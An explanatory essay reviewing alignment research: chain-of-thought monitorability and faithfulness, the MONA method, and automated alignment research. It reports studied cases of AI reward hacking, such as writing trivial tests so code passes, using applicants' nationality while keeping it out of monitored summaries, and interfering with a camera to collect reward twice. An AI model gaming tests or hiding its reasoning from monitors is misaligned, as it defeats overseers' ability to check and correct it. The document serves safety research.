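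Xin tested 25 versions of open models. These are the results for the Qwen3 models that had received further training after pretraining:

| Parameters | Correct without writing, two swaps | Correct without writing, four or more swaps | Answer follows the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 5% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 94% |
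| 14 billion | 58% | 4% | 100% |

Larger models relied more on their written steps. Some of the increase is because larger models track the boxes better, and a model that can't track them can't carry an error forward correctly. But even on problems where the smallest model's own steps had been correct up to the error, its answer followed the error only 44 per cent of the time.

With four or more swaps, no model did noticeably better without writing than the 4 per cent expected from guessing. With two swaps, the success rate without writing rose from 9 to 58 per cent as the models grew. So larger models need to write less on short problems, and much larger ones might manage four swaps internally. Xin's results only cover models up to 14 billion parameters, well below the size of many current models.

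The puzzle also tests only whether the answer depends on the steps, so it can't detect when a model uses every step it writes but leaves out a motive. On MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Xin cites, more capable models tended to be less monitorable, though monitoring worked better when the relevant information shaped the intermediate reasoning. According to The Stack, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of the company's previous models.

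### The effect of reinforcement learning

Xin also compared the Qwen3 models before and after post-training. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, reliance on the written steps differed by less than three percentage points. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. The rewards depended on correct answers and formatting, never on whether the reasoning was honest or clear. In most of the tests, they slipped a hint into a question and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies two rates:

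$$\text{score} = (\text{share of influenced answers caught}) \times (\text{share of other answers cleared})$$

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of influenced answers and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitorability usually rose early and then levelled off or fell. Training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, after which it fell 0.04 from that peak. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following raised it more, by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Science training made the larger model's reasoning on code problems considerably less monitorable. Improvements in task performance predicted these changes poorly.

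Xiong and colleagues think the gains came mainly from models responding more uniformly and attending more to the question. They found little sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. They also found lower monitorability on harder tasks. This seems to conflict with the argument that hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning, although a model may need to write out a calculation without needing to mention a hint.

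Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning more faithful. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 comparison of commercial and open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning was the strongest predictor of faithful reasoning, and model size did not predict it. But in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), the reasoning of models that also take images often became less faithful as training went on. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correct answers alone made reasoning slightly harder to follow, while training for faithfulness made it slightly easier.

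Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer). A clear explanation that leaves out the deciding hint would be legible but have poor coverage. Neither measure shows whether the model would have given the same answer without the explanation, which Xin tested by inserting errors.

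Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less informative and trained them to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about what the model will do. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability. If the method works on leading models, developers would have to do extra training to keep reasoning readable, and a developer under pressure could skip it.

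### MONA

Readable reasoning helps people notice bad behaviour, while MONA, the training method that rewards each step for an overseer's approval, is meant to keep an agent from learning some of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want.

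Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so it favours an early action that makes a later cheat possible. MONA cuts that connection:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing how things turn out.
3. The training program adds this approval to the action's immediate reward.
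4. It makes actions with a high total likelier, and ignores every later reward.

With $r_t$ for the immediate reward at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the approval, the two methods train each action to increase

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

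In one of the experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the code then earns 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which lead to a total of 1.9 rather than 1.4. MONA leaves out the code's reward when scoring the tests, so both kinds score 0.9 and neither is favoured.

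With ordinary training, the agent wrote simple tests and code that passed them but failed a better set of tests it never saw. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the summaries almost never triggered the penalty, yet the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Changing only the nationality on an application also changed the agent's decisions. The MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't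 depend on nationality.

The last environment was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

MONA removes the pressure to cheat instead of trying to outweigh it with a stronger prior. However, it doesn't prevent single-step cheating, and the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion. The overseer's approval also has to be a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the loan agent went back to using nationality.

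Whether MONA has an alignment tax depends on the measure. On the programming task, it earned less measured reward but produced better code, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would have rejected the better method. On tasks with a reliable reward, such as Go, MONA would lose real performance, as AlphaGo's 37th move suggests. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems were weak enough for developers to catch and fix most reward hacking.

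In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) revisited the original paper's grid environment. In DeepMind's released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm the original paper's results but aren't from an independent rerun.

Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned what to approve of. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training could make the agent competent again, or it could make it cheat again. Until someone tries it, MONA's good results on the grid depend on an overseer far better than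 any company could have in practice.

### Tracing failures to components

Modular systems may also be safer because their faults are easier to find. TiPToP's separate components helped its designers see what to repair, which is clearly useful for debugging. Showing a safety benefit would also require evidence that the repairs prevented more dangerous failures than the same effort spent on an end-to-end policy, and the experiments didn't address that.

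Some dangerous failures can also happen when every component works. A robot asked to put a metal fork in a toaster could see, plan and grasp perfectly and still do something dangerous. Interactions between components can also cause problems, as Drexler warned. In work summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Those teams were made of whole agents rather than narrow components, so the result is only indirect evidence against modular designs, but it does show that dividing up the work isn't safe in itself.

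### Automated alignment research

People designed MONA by thinking about incentives, as they did most alignment methods. If the bitter lesson applies to research too, automated search should eventually find better methods than people do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and made-up facts.

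For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results. Their score was the geometric mean of how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score

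$$(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.43$$

where an ordinary average would give 0.63, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

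For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. That is far too small to explain the gap on deception,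 but it could matter where the results were closer.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. That seems to support Sutton's view, but every run also began with a review of published research, so the agents had plenty of human knowledge either way. In a test on flattery, removing the review lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, but if these differences hold up, the hand-built structure around the agents improved their scores.

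Hand-designed alignment methods seem to face the same pressure as hand-built game programs, at least where a benchmark can score the result. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reduced several safety failures with little human help. However, a search that ranked methods by measured reward on MONA's programming task would have rejected MONA.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. On such tasks, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. Existing tests already miss serious problems. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. People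 may therefore keep designing methods by hand longest for tasks that lack a good measure of success, where it is also hardest to tell whether a hand-designed method works.

### Varying structure and scale together

None of these studies varied safety structure and scale together in a deployed agent. Xin varied model size but tested it on a puzzle. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training method but used one language model. Chen and colleagues carried their fixes over to larger models but didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would usually do next.

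To test whether a safeguard survives training and scale, an experimenter could run the same agent with and without it. The safeguard might be a required plan or a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Using four model sizes and three amounts of further training would give 24 conditions. The experimenter could then see whether the safeguard prevents as much harm in the largest, most heavily trained model as in the smallest, and whether it reduces performance more.

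The number of tasks is one obstacle. Suppose the agent does something harmful in 1 per cent of tasks without the safeguard and 0.5 per cent with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995}{(0.01 - 0.005)^2} \approx 4{,}700 \text{ tasks}$$

or about 112,000 in all. At \$10 a task, that would cost \$1.1 million, which a company that trains leading models could easily afford. If the harm were ten times rarer, the experiment would need ten times as many tasks. For the rarest and worst harms, experimenters would have to build situations that make the harm more likely, as OpenAI did when it gave its models impossible tasks, and then argue that the safeguard would work as well in ordinary use.
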